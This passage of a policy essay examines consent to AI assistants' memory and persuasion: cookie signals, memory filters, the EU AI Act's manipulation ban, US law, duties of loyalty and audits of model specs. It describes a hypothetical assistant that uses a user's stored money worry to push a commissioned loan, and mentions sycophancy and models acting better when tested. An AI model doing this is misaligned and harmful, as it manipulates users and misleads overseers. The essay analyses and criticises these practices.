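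Article 50 can be worthwhile even if it does not weaken persuasion. Someone may want to know whether the companion comforting them is human, whatever effect the answer has on their opinions. But the rule covers only part of what a person needs to know to consent to persuasion. A user who reads "This is an AI" and keeps chatting has not learned the chatbot's aim or method, so they have not agreed to either.

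Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding a disclosure of intent to the identity label. The idea comes from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require ads to name their sponsors and explain how personal data determined who received them. Those rules do not cover chatbots. Campaigns are unlikely to volunteer the information, since people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Disclosure also relies on the organization behind the chatbot to describe its aims truthfully, so the researchers want these statements to be binding and open to audit.

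### Disclosure without a way to refuse

Consent requires a choice as well as the information that disclosure provides. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned the chatbot's goal, but had to complete at least two rounds of conversation to finish the study. Ten people who saw the card with the instructions left before starting the chat, compared with five who saw only the AI label. Those who stayed did not necessarily welcome the persuasion, because they could avoid it only by abandoning the study. Salvi and colleagues' shoppers likewise could not ask for a neutral chatbot after being warned.

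No published experiment appears to have let people refuse persuasion and keep using the same service, so we don't know how many would refuse, or whether those who agreed would be persuaded more than they expected. The results so far may underestimate the value of informing people, because they may find it easier to use a warning to decide whether to start a conversation than to resist influence during one. The warnings about flattery fit this possibility, since they made people less inclined to return to the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence.

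*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them to change their opinion. Their answers can show what people dislike, but nobody had to decide whether to give up a useful service. In the cookie research, people often chose different settings from the ones they said they preferred.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human, then gave some a real conversation with the partner they had chosen and others a real conversation with the one they hadn't. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, but it changed later preferences even among those who hadn't. The study concerned comfort rather than persuasion, and people could not decline the conversation, but its design would suit a test of consent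 to persuasion. Researchers could ask people whether they want an assistant to argue for something, honour the answer for some and override it for others, then debrief them. Comparing people who gave the same answer would separate the effect of the persuasion from differences between those who accept it and those who don't.

Users may already have an informal way to refuse sponsored advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a short request of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) to the prompt removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested, though it did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. The tests involved only models, so they don't show whether people would think to make such a request. People who don't suspect that the assistant is selling anything have no reason to, and in the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of those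 whose chatbot tried to persuade them without disclosing it noticed any bias.

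## Can consent be made to work better?

Consent fails for several reasons, which call for different fixes. People face too many requests, they agree to let an assistant remember what they say before they know what they will tell it, and they often misunderstand what the controls do. Some fixes reduce one of these problems but make another worse.

### One setting for every site

In the cookie research, a single choice in the browser did far better than any banner. Global Privacy Control is a working example of such a choice. When a user switches it on, the browser adds a signal to each request it sends to a website, indicating that the user objects to the sale or sharing of their data. According to Khoshbakht (2026), California and several other American states treat the signal as binding, while the EU has left website operators to decide whether to honor it.

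Whether consent signals work depends more on legal force than on technology. Dachwitz (2026) recalls in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that some browsers added one such signal, Do Not Track, more than 15 years ago, and the advertising industry ignored it. Germany later created a legal framework for services that manage people's consent, but a government regulation lets websites disregard the signals these services send. By June 2026, the German data protection commissioner had certified only one such service.

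In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make signals binding throughout the EU. Under Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, websites would have had to respect preferences that people set in a browser, an operating system or a specialized program. People could have signaled acceptance as well as refusal, and made different choices for different sites. The Commission would have exempted news media to protect their advertising income. Partly because of such gaps, banners might have remained common. Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, thought the proposal was unlikely to end them soon.

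The privacy organization noyb leads a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics that supports binding signals. In noyb's *Open Letter* of September 2026, the coalition argues that signals would save Europeans hundreds of millions of hours a year and help people who lack the technical skill to refuse tracking now. It adds that the idea is neither new nor complicated, because browsers already send websites a user's preferred language.

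Google played a central role in lobbying against the proposal, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Germany and France also opposed it. In June 2026, a majority of governments wanted to delete the proposal and asked for an economic impact assessment, Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *EU governments' talks on digital simplification rules fail to reach consensus*.

The economic worry is reasonable. If one click refuses tracking everywhere, more people will refuse, and sites that depend on targeted advertising will lose income. But some of that income comes from people who tried to refuse and failed, and publishers have no good claim to it. Their better argument is that a single setting would also refuse tracking on behalf of readers who dislike it in general but would accept it to support a local newspaper. Site-by-site preferences would solve this problem but would bring back some of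 the decisions the signal was supposed to remove. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the coalition wants signals that bind each company for each purpose. These would be even more precise than site-by-site preferences.

The Council, which represents the EU's governments, dropped Article 88b from the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026. Under the Council's position, sites would instead need no consent for six purposes, such as measuring ads matched only to the page a visitor is reading. After a refusal, they would have to wait four months before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

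The European Parliament could still restore the signals, but by 25 October it had not adopted a position, which it must do before negotiations with the Council can begin. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Earlier that month, the political camps were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

A four-month wait would reduce the number of banners, but it would still let a site keep asking until the visitor accepts. Suppose a visitor who dislikes tracking accepts by mistake one time in ten. A site that asks every four months can ask six times in two years, and the chance that the visitor accepts at least once is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. If the site stops asking as soon as someone accepts, the mistaken acceptance lasts longer than any of the refusals did. Visitors who delete their cookies will probably also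 delete the record of their refusal, so the site will ask them again sooner.

A standing refusal is easier to justify than a standing acceptance, because someone who accepts tracking everywhere permits far more than they can picture. Refusing authorizes nothing, so it hardly matters whether the person could picture every company affected. A browser signal is of little use for an assistant's memory, because the company already has the conversations and users need a say in which parts it keeps.

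### Keeping chosen subjects out of memory

For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 American users about things they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. The researchers collected 179 incidents and sorted them into 15 categories. Some of these resemble the GDPR's special categories, such as health, beliefs and ethnic background. Others, such as negative self-image, emotional vulnerability and tensions with friends or colleagues, do not. Even ordinary subjects can include sensitive details. A user might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job.

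The researchers then built FENCE, a filter that keeps conversations about protected subjects out of memory. Before the first chat, users see the 15 categories, all initially protected, and remove protection from any they want the assistant to remember. A small language model checks each message against the categories still protected. If it finds a protected subject, the assistant can still use the information in its answer, but nothing from that conversation enters memory, and the conversation disappears after 24 hours by default. A notice above the text box names the category that triggered the protection, and the user can choose to keep the conversation or let it into memory.

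Fifteen people tried both FENCE and a version with only ordinary memory controls, using an invented situation based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget. Twelve found the assistant's memory easier to understand with FENCE, and ten trusted it more. The median rating of mental effort on a nine-point scale was 3 with FENCE and 4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. FENCE spared people from cleaning up afterwards, but they had to set up categories and decide on exceptions.

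The same test produced evidence against relying on ordinary controls. When the researchers asked the 15 participants to imagine that they didn't want the assistant to keep the information, only three found the memory page by themselves. Seven told the assistant to forget it, and two deleted the conversation. If most people can't find the list of memories, a company can't assume they approve of the entries they leave there.

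These one-hour sessions with the researchers' own prototype can't show whether people would still like FENCE after a few months, when its mistakes might annoy them. On 1,300 test messages, the model built into FENCE found 82 percent of the sensitive categories that human judges had found, and 32 percent of the categories it reported were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger model, found 94 percent and had about the same share of false alarms. Most of the test messages were sensitive, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the reported categories in everyday use.

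Xu and colleagues argue that wrongly filtering out a fact does less harm than failing to filter a sensitive one, because a user can add a forgotten fact back but may never be sure that an unwanted memory is gone. Wrongly filtering still does considerable harm when the filter excludes whole conversations. One participant noted that a single remark could keep months of unrelated material in a long-running chat out of memory. The same person wanted an assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past, which the filter would treat as sensitive.

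A company can ask for consent when a sensitive detail comes up, so that the user has a real example to consider, rather than relying only on rules set in advance. Claude's one-time offer to remember sensitive topics works this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude doesn't go back to save what users said before they accepted.

But people often reveal such things when they are in no state to decide whether an AI should remember them. Some of the people Xu and colleagues surveyed had done so while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. An answer given then would be little more reliable than the grieving user's answer to the companion app at one in the morning. A safer method is to keep the detail out of memory at first and ask the next day, before the conversation disappears.

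Anthropic has moved in the other direction on timing. Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended, but since August 2026 it has added to memory during them. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes a pause in which users might have decided a conversation wasn't worth keeping.

### Explanations for different readers

People can set good rules only if they understand the choices. Biselli, Utz and Reuter (2024), in *Supporting Informed Choices about Browser Cookies*, tried to improve understanding by writing three versions of a cookie banner for people with high, medium and low privacy knowledge, measured with a 20-question test. The high-knowledge version briefly described what each type of cookie does, as a reminder. The medium-knowledge version added examples, and the low-knowledge version used simpler words and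 everyday cases such as a shopping basket. All three versions offered the same three equally prominent choices on one page, then let people confirm or change their answer.

The researchers asked 157 people to choose cookies on seven simulated websites. A person would end up with 65 cookies by accepting only the necessary ones on every site, and 259 by accepting all of them. Usability scores run from 0 to 100.

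| Banner | Mean cookies accepted | Median | Mean usability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The websites' own banners | 173 | 231 | 63 |
| New banner, written for a different level of knowledge | 99 | 65 | 72 |
| New banner, written for the reader's level | 76 | 65 | 83 |

The new design accounts for most of the improvement. Tailoring can explain only the drop from 99 to 76, and probably not all of that. The comparison group got a text meant for people who knew more or less than they did, so the experiment shows that a badly matched text does worse. It doesn't show that three versions are better than one good explanation written for everybody.

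The experiment divided 113 people with high privacy knowledge and only nine with low knowledge among three banners, so it included very few of the people who most need a better explanation. Everyone had also just taken a test about privacy, which may have made them read more carefully than they would at home. Biselli and colleagues measured choices and usability but not comprehension, so we can't tell whether people who accepted fewer cookies understood the explanation or just found the button for refusing.

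Unlike a consent banner, an AI assistant could explain its memory in conversation and answer questions about it. But to fit the explanation to the user, the company has to test or profile the user to learn how much they understand. A company with a profile could also use it to fit the explanation to what would make that user agree. The assistant in the invented case would be good at this because it has learned what kinds of argument its user gives in to. Users would be safer if the company wrote a short explanation and a longer one with examples in advance, and let users choose between them.

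### Consent with an end date

Even a clear explanation describes only what a company does at the time. Before their experiment, Biselli and colleagues interviewed 19 people about what they wanted from cookie settings. Several who knew a lot about privacy liked personalized ads while they were shopping for something, but found them annoying once they had bought it. They wanted their permission to expire automatically, one at the end of the browsing session, another after three days and another after several weeks.

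Consent with an end date would suit much of what an assistant remembers. A user planning a wedding may want the assistant to remember the guest list until June, but has no reason to let the company keep it for ten years. Expiry also limits the damage from a careless "yes". And if the company has since added a new use for the data, such as advertising, it can't continue past the end date without asking again.

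Permissions that expire are hard to handle on their end date. If the company asks for renewal, five permissions that each last three months will produce 20 requests a year, and tired users will renew them without reading. If the permissions lapse, users have no requests to answer, but the assistant may lose important information. A user with a nut allergy who has relied on the assistant for a year could be in danger if it stopped taking the allergy into account without warning.

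How long permission lasts should therefore depend on the fact being remembered. Permission to remember a wedding can expire without the assistant asking about it, while an allergy should stay until the user removes it. For other lasting facts, a yearly review would be less tiring than separate renewals. The company could show everything it has stored on one page and mark entries the assistant hasn't used for deletion. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of a few people's wishes about cookies rather than a test of what happens when permissions expire.

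### Software that consents for the user

People who don't want to make all these choices could leave them to software. The simplest kind asks a few questions about privacy and applies the answers everywhere. More ambitious versions rely on data from other people. Researchers collect many users' decisions, such as which phone apps may see their location, and sort the users into a few groups with similar preferences. The software works out which group a new user belongs to and recommends that group's usual choices. Biselli and colleagues cite a one-week trial in which people accepted about 80 percent of such recommendations, though some may have accepted them just because that was easy.

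*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of what people want from an assistant's memory. In it, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer with access to their personal memories and the other without. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 39 percent of the time and the answer without it 42 percent.

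The researchers compared the two answers in each pair on up to a dozen features, such as how relevant the memories were and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the person. They then estimated the probability p that the person would prefer the answer with memory:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each w is a weight learned from people's choices. The constant b adjusts for people's general preference for or against answers that use memory. If people tend to reject answers that make unwarranted assumptions, the weight on that feature lowers p.

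The method correctly predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences among people whose choices it hadn't learned from. It may not be possible to do much better, because people aren't consistent. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, or 74 percent if their first preference had been strong. An ordinary language model used as a judge predicted only 59.6 percent of strong preferences, and such judges chose the answer with memory much more often than people did. Software that relied on them to make decisions about memory would probably allow it to be used too often.

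Even if software always predicted correctly how a user would answer a request for consent, the user still wouldn't have given that answer. People can, however, authorize an agent to decide for them, as they do when they let a lawyer sign a contract. The permission then comes from their instructions and extends no further. An agent told to accept whatever a shop needs to deliver an order has no authority to accept advertising, even if it predicts with high confidence that the user wouldn't mind.

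Software needs less authority to refuse on a user's behalf than to accept. If it wrongly refuses, the user loses some convenience but hasn't permitted anything. It could therefore refuse based on a prediction, accept only under a rule the user has set, and ask when no rule applies. A prediction is especially weak evidence of consent for health data, where European law may require an express statement from the person.

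Delegation is much less trustworthy when the company asking for permission also makes the agent that grants it. A home buyer wouldn't let the seller's lawyer set the price. The agent could favor the company even if the company didn't cheat. If the company trained it on users' past choices, many of them made on screens with a hidden refusal option or a preset switch, the agent would treat the effects of these dark patterns as users' preferences and repeat them on every new request.

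An independent agent would avoid this conflict. Some of the people Biselli and colleagues interviewed wanted open-source software because they distrusted whoever might develop a new cookie tool. But an independent agent is useful only if companies have to respect its answers, as the Commission's Article 88b would have required.

### A memory screen for one user

Suppose the user in the invented case gets a better screen than the one with the large "Continue" button. This user wants the assistant to remember recipes, forget health details and never try to sell anything. The new screen has three switches, all off.

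| Switch | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Remember what I cook and like to eat | Turns it on |
| Remember details about my health | Leaves it off |
| Promote products to me, or use what I say to sell me things | Leaves it off |

The user makes three decisions but has to change only one switch. Anyone who skips the screen gives no permission. Some people who would enjoy the recipe memory will leave it off, but the assistant can offer it again when they next ask what to cook.

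The nut allergy is a health detail, but it is also the fact that matters most when the assistant suggests a recipe. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude can remember if users turn on sensitive topics, but the same switch also covers religion, politics and gender identity. On the redesigned screen, health would stay off, and the assistant would offer to keep this one fact for use with food. This would add a fourth decision, which is worthwhile because the user can see exactly what the choice affects.

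Using old conversations may require separate consent. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that Claude has one setting for searching past chats and another for saved memory. A health detail that was never saved to memory could therefore resurface from an old chat, unless the user knows about both settings or the company combines them.

Recipes can also reveal a user's health. If the assistant remembers that a user avoids sugar and counts carbohydrates at every meal, it can guess that the user has diabetes even if it has no record of a diagnosis. To keep its promise about health, the company would have to stop the assistant from making such inferences, or ask the user about inferences as well as facts.

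Together, the extra questions bring back consent fatigue, even though each one seems reasonable. If the company used the 15 categories from FENCE, added recipes, and asked separately whether the assistant may store, use and mention each kind of information, the user would face 16 × 3, or 48, questions. At 7.34 seconds each, the time people spent on a neutral cookie banner, these would take almost six minutes. Dividing "use" into tone, advice, news, advertising and prices would make seven questions for each kind of information, or 112 in total, and take almost 14 minutes. If every permission also expired after three months, the user would face 448 questions a year, and most people would start tapping whatever dismissed them long before the end.

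A company should therefore ask users only when their preferences differ and a wrong guess would matter, as with the allergy. It doesn't need to ask every user about higher prices, since hardly anyone would agree to them. The other settings can stay off until someone looks for them.

The switch for sales is short and clear, but the user can't easily check that it works. They could find a note about a diagnosis in a complete list of memories, but they can't see whether the assistant recommended a saucepan because they love soup or because the manufacturer paid it to. Most people in the book experiment didn't notice when a chatbot secretly promoted certain titles. A user who has turned sales off has even less reason to suspect a promotion, and has to trust the company unless somebody else can inspect what the assistant does.

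## Safeguards that do not depend on consent

A carmaker may not sell a new car without brakes, even to a buyer who signs a form accepting the danger. It does not matter how carefully the buyer read the form, because the law bans the sale. Similar rules could protect people who use AI assistants. A regulator would then decide whether a practice is acceptable, regardless of whether the user agreed to it.

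Suppose Rosa tells a shopping assistant in March that she has lost some shifts at work and is worried about the rent. The assistant stores this. In May her washing machine breaks, and she asks for a cheap replacement. The assistant suggests a €600 machine on credit and adds, "I know money has been stressing you out. Spread the cost and take one worry off your mind." The loan has an annual rate of 39.9 percent, so Rosa would pay about €35 a month for two years, or €835 in all. The lender pays the assistant's company a commission, which the assistant doesn't mention.

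When Rosa signed up, she turned on a switch labelled "Use what you remember about me to suggest products and ways to pay". The company will argue that this covers the offer. Rosa could reply that she expected tips for saving money, not a sales pitch from a lender. A rule that doesn't depend on consent can protect her whoever wins that argument.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems outright. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

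1. A company puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or in fact distort it. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently than they otherwise would.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

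Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. An authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

Neither ban requires bad intent. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training because people rate it higher when it uses them. A company can therefore break the law before its staff notice that its assistant uses guilt to influence people. However, the Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.

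Consent still matters under the ban in Article 5(1)(a), but the article contains no general exception for people who agreed. In one of the Commission's examples, an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster is not manipulative if it is open about this and users freely agree. Consent helps a company only as evidence that the influence was open and freely chosen, and turning on a setting is poor evidence of that if the assistant misleads the user months later.

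The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, relies on accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. Personalized advertising can be lawful persuasion, but a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy is not.

Rosa's case is close to that last example. It is also close to one the Commission gives for Article 5(1)(b), in which an algorithm targets people in low-income areas who are in dire financial trouble with adverts for predatory financial products. The Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation. A few lost shifts might not, and a legal loan for a washing machine might not be predatory. An authority would also have to show that €235 in interest is a significant harm. That would be easier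 if Rosa were already behind with the rent and likely to miss payments.

This condition is the ban's main weakness. Suppose an assistant uses guilt to sell a million people a €5 product they don't want. The company takes €5 million, but the Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) criticizes existing safeguards for concentrating on harmful outcomes and neglecting the harm done by the process of manipulation itself. EU consumer law fills part of the gap. It does not require a significant effect on each individual, so a consumer authority could still treat the guilt trip as an unfair commercial practice.

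Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as "highly fragmented and decentralized". The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

### American law on unfair and deceptive practices

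In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Under long-standing FTC policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury, so the million unwanted €5 purchases could meet that part of the test.

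The word "avoid" makes consent relevant again, because the company would argue that Rosa could have avoided the loan by saying no. The FTC could answer that she had no reason to be on her guard, since she didn't know that the lender was paying for the recommendation. The book experiment supports this answer, because most participants didn't notice that a chatbot was promoting certain titles. The FTC could also make a good case for deception based on the hidden commission, and that case wouldn't depend on whether Rosa could have refused.

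The FTC has used these powers against dark patterns. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of tricking players into unwanted purchases. But the FTC usually acts only after people have lost money. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence under the main law on unfair practices, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' losses. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws.

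For loans, a 2010 federal law adds a ban on "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on a company to act in the consumer's interests. The wording fits an assistant that presents itself as an adviser but earns sales commission, provided the company's role in the lending brings it under the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the main federal enforcer, and the Trump administration has tried to shrink it drastically since 2025.

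### Companion chatbots and children

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In New York, the chatbot must remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. In California, when a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must give similar reminders and suggest a break, and the company must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material away from the user. New York's attorney general enforces the state's law, while Californians injured by a violation can sue the company.

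The crisis procedures may save lives. The reminders are unlikely to weaken a companion's influence, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an AI label had no detectable effect on persuasion. Neither law specifically forbids a companion from saying that it will be lonely if the user cancels. California's protections for minors depend on what the company knows about a user's age. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage certain harms. He feared the bill would amount to a total ban.

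European law goes further for children. The Commission considers that an AI companion exploits children's age if it fosters an unhealthy attachment that causes them serious psychological harm. Lonely adults get less protection. The Commission does not treat loneliness as a specific economic or social situation, because anyone can experience it, so lonely adults have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which requires proof of manipulative or deceptive techniques. Rosa is an adult using a shopping assistant, so the laws on companions don't help her.

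### A duty of loyalty

The law bars doctors and lawyers from using people's secrets against them, even if those people never negotiated such a promise. Jack Balkin, a legal scholar, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some digital companies should have similar duties because they know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies and can't easily check what they do. Balkin would let these companies earn money from data, but not invite people's trust and then betray it.

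Richards and Hartzog proposed a stricter rule in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would stop companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. In later work, Richards and Hartzog suggested rules for particular activities, including personalization and attempts to influence users. Under such rules, Rosa's assistant could remember that she is short of money and use that to find her a cheaper machine, but not to earn commission from a lender at her expense.

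In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. A company that depends on targeted advertising earns more by acting against its users' interests, so it can't serve both shareholders and users. Doctors are a poor comparison, since they don't earn most of their income by selling access to their patients.

Balkin replies that directors must pursue profit within the law. A chemical company's directors can't justify illegal pollution by citing their shareholders' interests, and a law against betraying users would limit them in the same way. This answers the legal part of the objection but not the commercial part, because a company with a strong motive to exploit its users will interpret "best interests" as loosely as a court allows. A duty of loyalty therefore also needs specific prohibitions, such as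 a ban on undisclosed commissions.

Whether users can waive the duty also matters. A lawyer's client can accept some conflicts of interest after a full explanation, usually in writing. If Rosa could release the company from its duty by flipping a switch at sign-up, the duty would still depend on her consent.

Daniel Solove, also a legal scholar, offers a compromise in *Murky Consent* (2024). He thinks most consent to the use of personal data lies somewhere between full agreement and none, and that the law should treat it as a weak and restricted licence. Companies that rely on it would still have to meet reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risks. Rosa's switch would then let the assistant use her budget to compare washing machines, but probably not use her anxiety to sell her a loan. A company couldn't always tell in advance what its licence allowed. Solove accepts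 that uncertainty because it gives companies a reason to be careful.

These duties remain largely proposals, and courts and regulators would have to enforce them. The Data Care Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would have let the FTC and the states enforce a duty of loyalty, but Congress has not passed it.

### Limits on what companies keep and use

A company can't exploit a worry that it never stored. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to delete it once they no longer need it. National data protection authorities enforce these rules whether or not the user consented. A shopping assistant might need to know that Rosa wants to spend less than €400, but it doesn't need to record that she is afraid of losing her flat, or to keep her budget after she has bought the machine.

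A company can weaken data minimization by defining its purpose broadly. A shop can hardly explain why it needs to know about a customer's rent, but a general assistant that promises help with "everyday life" could claim to need almost anything. Minimization therefore works best for products with a narrow job. For general assistants, it makes more sense to limit what the company may do with the information it holds.

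One such limit is a barrier between memory and advertising. The system that answers Rosa's questions could read her memory, but the system that chooses adverts and paid suggestions could not. Adverts could still draw on the current conversation, as they do in ChatGPT when users turn ad personalization off. If Rosa asked about washing machines, she could see adverts for them, but not a loan offer based on what she said in March.

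However, the current conversation can reveal a lot by itself. If Rosa writes, "My washing machine broke and I can't even pay the rent", a lender can reach her through the current topic alone. The barrier would also need a rule that keeps credit adverts out of conversations about financial hardship. It would have to cover the assistant's own recommendations too, since a paid suggestion inside an answer serves the same purpose as an advert below it.

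Parts of this barrier already exist in Europe. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting adverts by profiling people on their health, religion or other special categories of data, even if they consent. Those categories do not include money worries. The barrier would cost companies money. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) reports that adverts based on people's behaviour achieved Google's highest conversion rates, the share of people who respond to an advert. But an inspector could check the barrier from technical records of whether the advertising system read a user's memory, which is much easier than proving that an assistant manipulated someone.

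### Rules that developers set for their models

AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the version of 29 October 2026, which is based on five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use memories to judge what a user wants.

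In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the "red-line principles" that include this promise are unchanged. In the new version, OpenAI also tells models to consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. A model can raise such points, but it must not treat its prediction of a user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

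A model that followed this guidance would tell Rosa that the loan adds €235 to the price and might ask whether she had considered a second-hand machine. It wouldn't decide for her that she should avoid debt.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against the users' interests. A retailer therefore couldn't properly instruct Claude to bring up Rosa's anxiety to sell the loan.

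These rules can take effect before any regulator could act, because they shape the answer before the user reads it. But each company writes, interprets and enforces its own rules, and can drop one that costs it too much. Training a model on a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

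### What outside tests can verify

*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. The researchers turned more than 100 rules into test prompts, gave them to 16 models from six developers, and had AI models judge the answers. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. They also cite an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this.

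An auditor could test Rosa's assistant by setting up 1,000 pairs of accounts that are identical except that one account in each pair has a memory of the worry about rent. The auditor then asks for a cheap washing machine from every account. Suppose the assistant offers a loan to 4 percent of the accounts without the worry and 9 percent of those with it. The difference of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor would have good evidence that the assistant uses the worry to decide who gets a loan offer.

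The same test couldn't show why the assistant offers loans to worried people. It might do so because it predicts that they need credit, or because its training rewarded it for completed sales. To find out, the auditor would need the company's instructions to the model, its contracts with lenders and the goals it used in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that some of the Spec's commitments go beyond behaviour that anyone can measure directly.

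Slow influence is also hard to test. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that persuasion over a long series of conversations can proceed in steps too small to notice. A test of single answers would miss it. A model might also behave better when it detects a test, which the Commission gives as an example of a deceptive technique. Auditors therefore need samples of real conversations as well as invented ones. Companies could reduce the privacy risk of sharing real conversations by removing names and letting auditors examine the records only on the company's computers.

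### When people want to be influenced

People often want to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues point to widespread demand for persuasive techniques in weight management, education and learning new skills. They also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may give a client sound medical reasons to exercise and shame the client in the same session. A rule that allowed only rational argument would prevent a smoker from hiring a coach to nag them.

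Rosa might want the loan, too. Without a washing machine, she could spend €12 a week at a launderette, or about €1,250 over two years. The loan would cost her €835 and leave her with a machine. A rule that banned any mention of credit to people with money worries would treat her as incapable of doing this sum, and could cost her more than €400.

Most of the safeguards avoid this result because they restrict the company's conduct rather than Rosa's choices. With a barrier between memory and advertising, she can still ask, "Could I pay for this monthly?", and the assistant can compare several loans, including ones that earn the company nothing. She would no longer get an unrequested offer chosen by someone who stands to profit from her anxiety.

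Some people would be worse off without the pitch. Suppose 100 worried users take the loan because of it. Eighty save €100 each, €8,000 in total, while 20 fall behind and lose €600 each, €12,000 in total. Banning the pitch would prevent a net loss of €4,000, but the 80 would miss out on their savings. Lawmakers can defend the ban more easily if those 80 people can still get the same loan by asking for it than if the ban removes the loan altogether.

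The objection is stronger when the stakes are low and the user chose the aim. An adult learning Spanish doesn't need protection from an app that uses guilt to make them practise, so long as they can turn that feature off. The Commission takes a similar view of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It does not expect temporary discomfort to count as significant harm, since the health benefits outweigh it. The objection is weak for young children, who can't yet judge the influence they would be agreeing to.

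### Where each safeguard would stop the loan

Ordinary lending law provides a last check. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess whether a borrower is likely to repay and to refuse the loan if they are not. The table lists all the safeguards in the order they could help Rosa.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Would it stop the loan? |
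|---|---|---|
| Minimization and expiry | When the assistant stores the worry | Yes for a shopping assistant, less surely for a general one |
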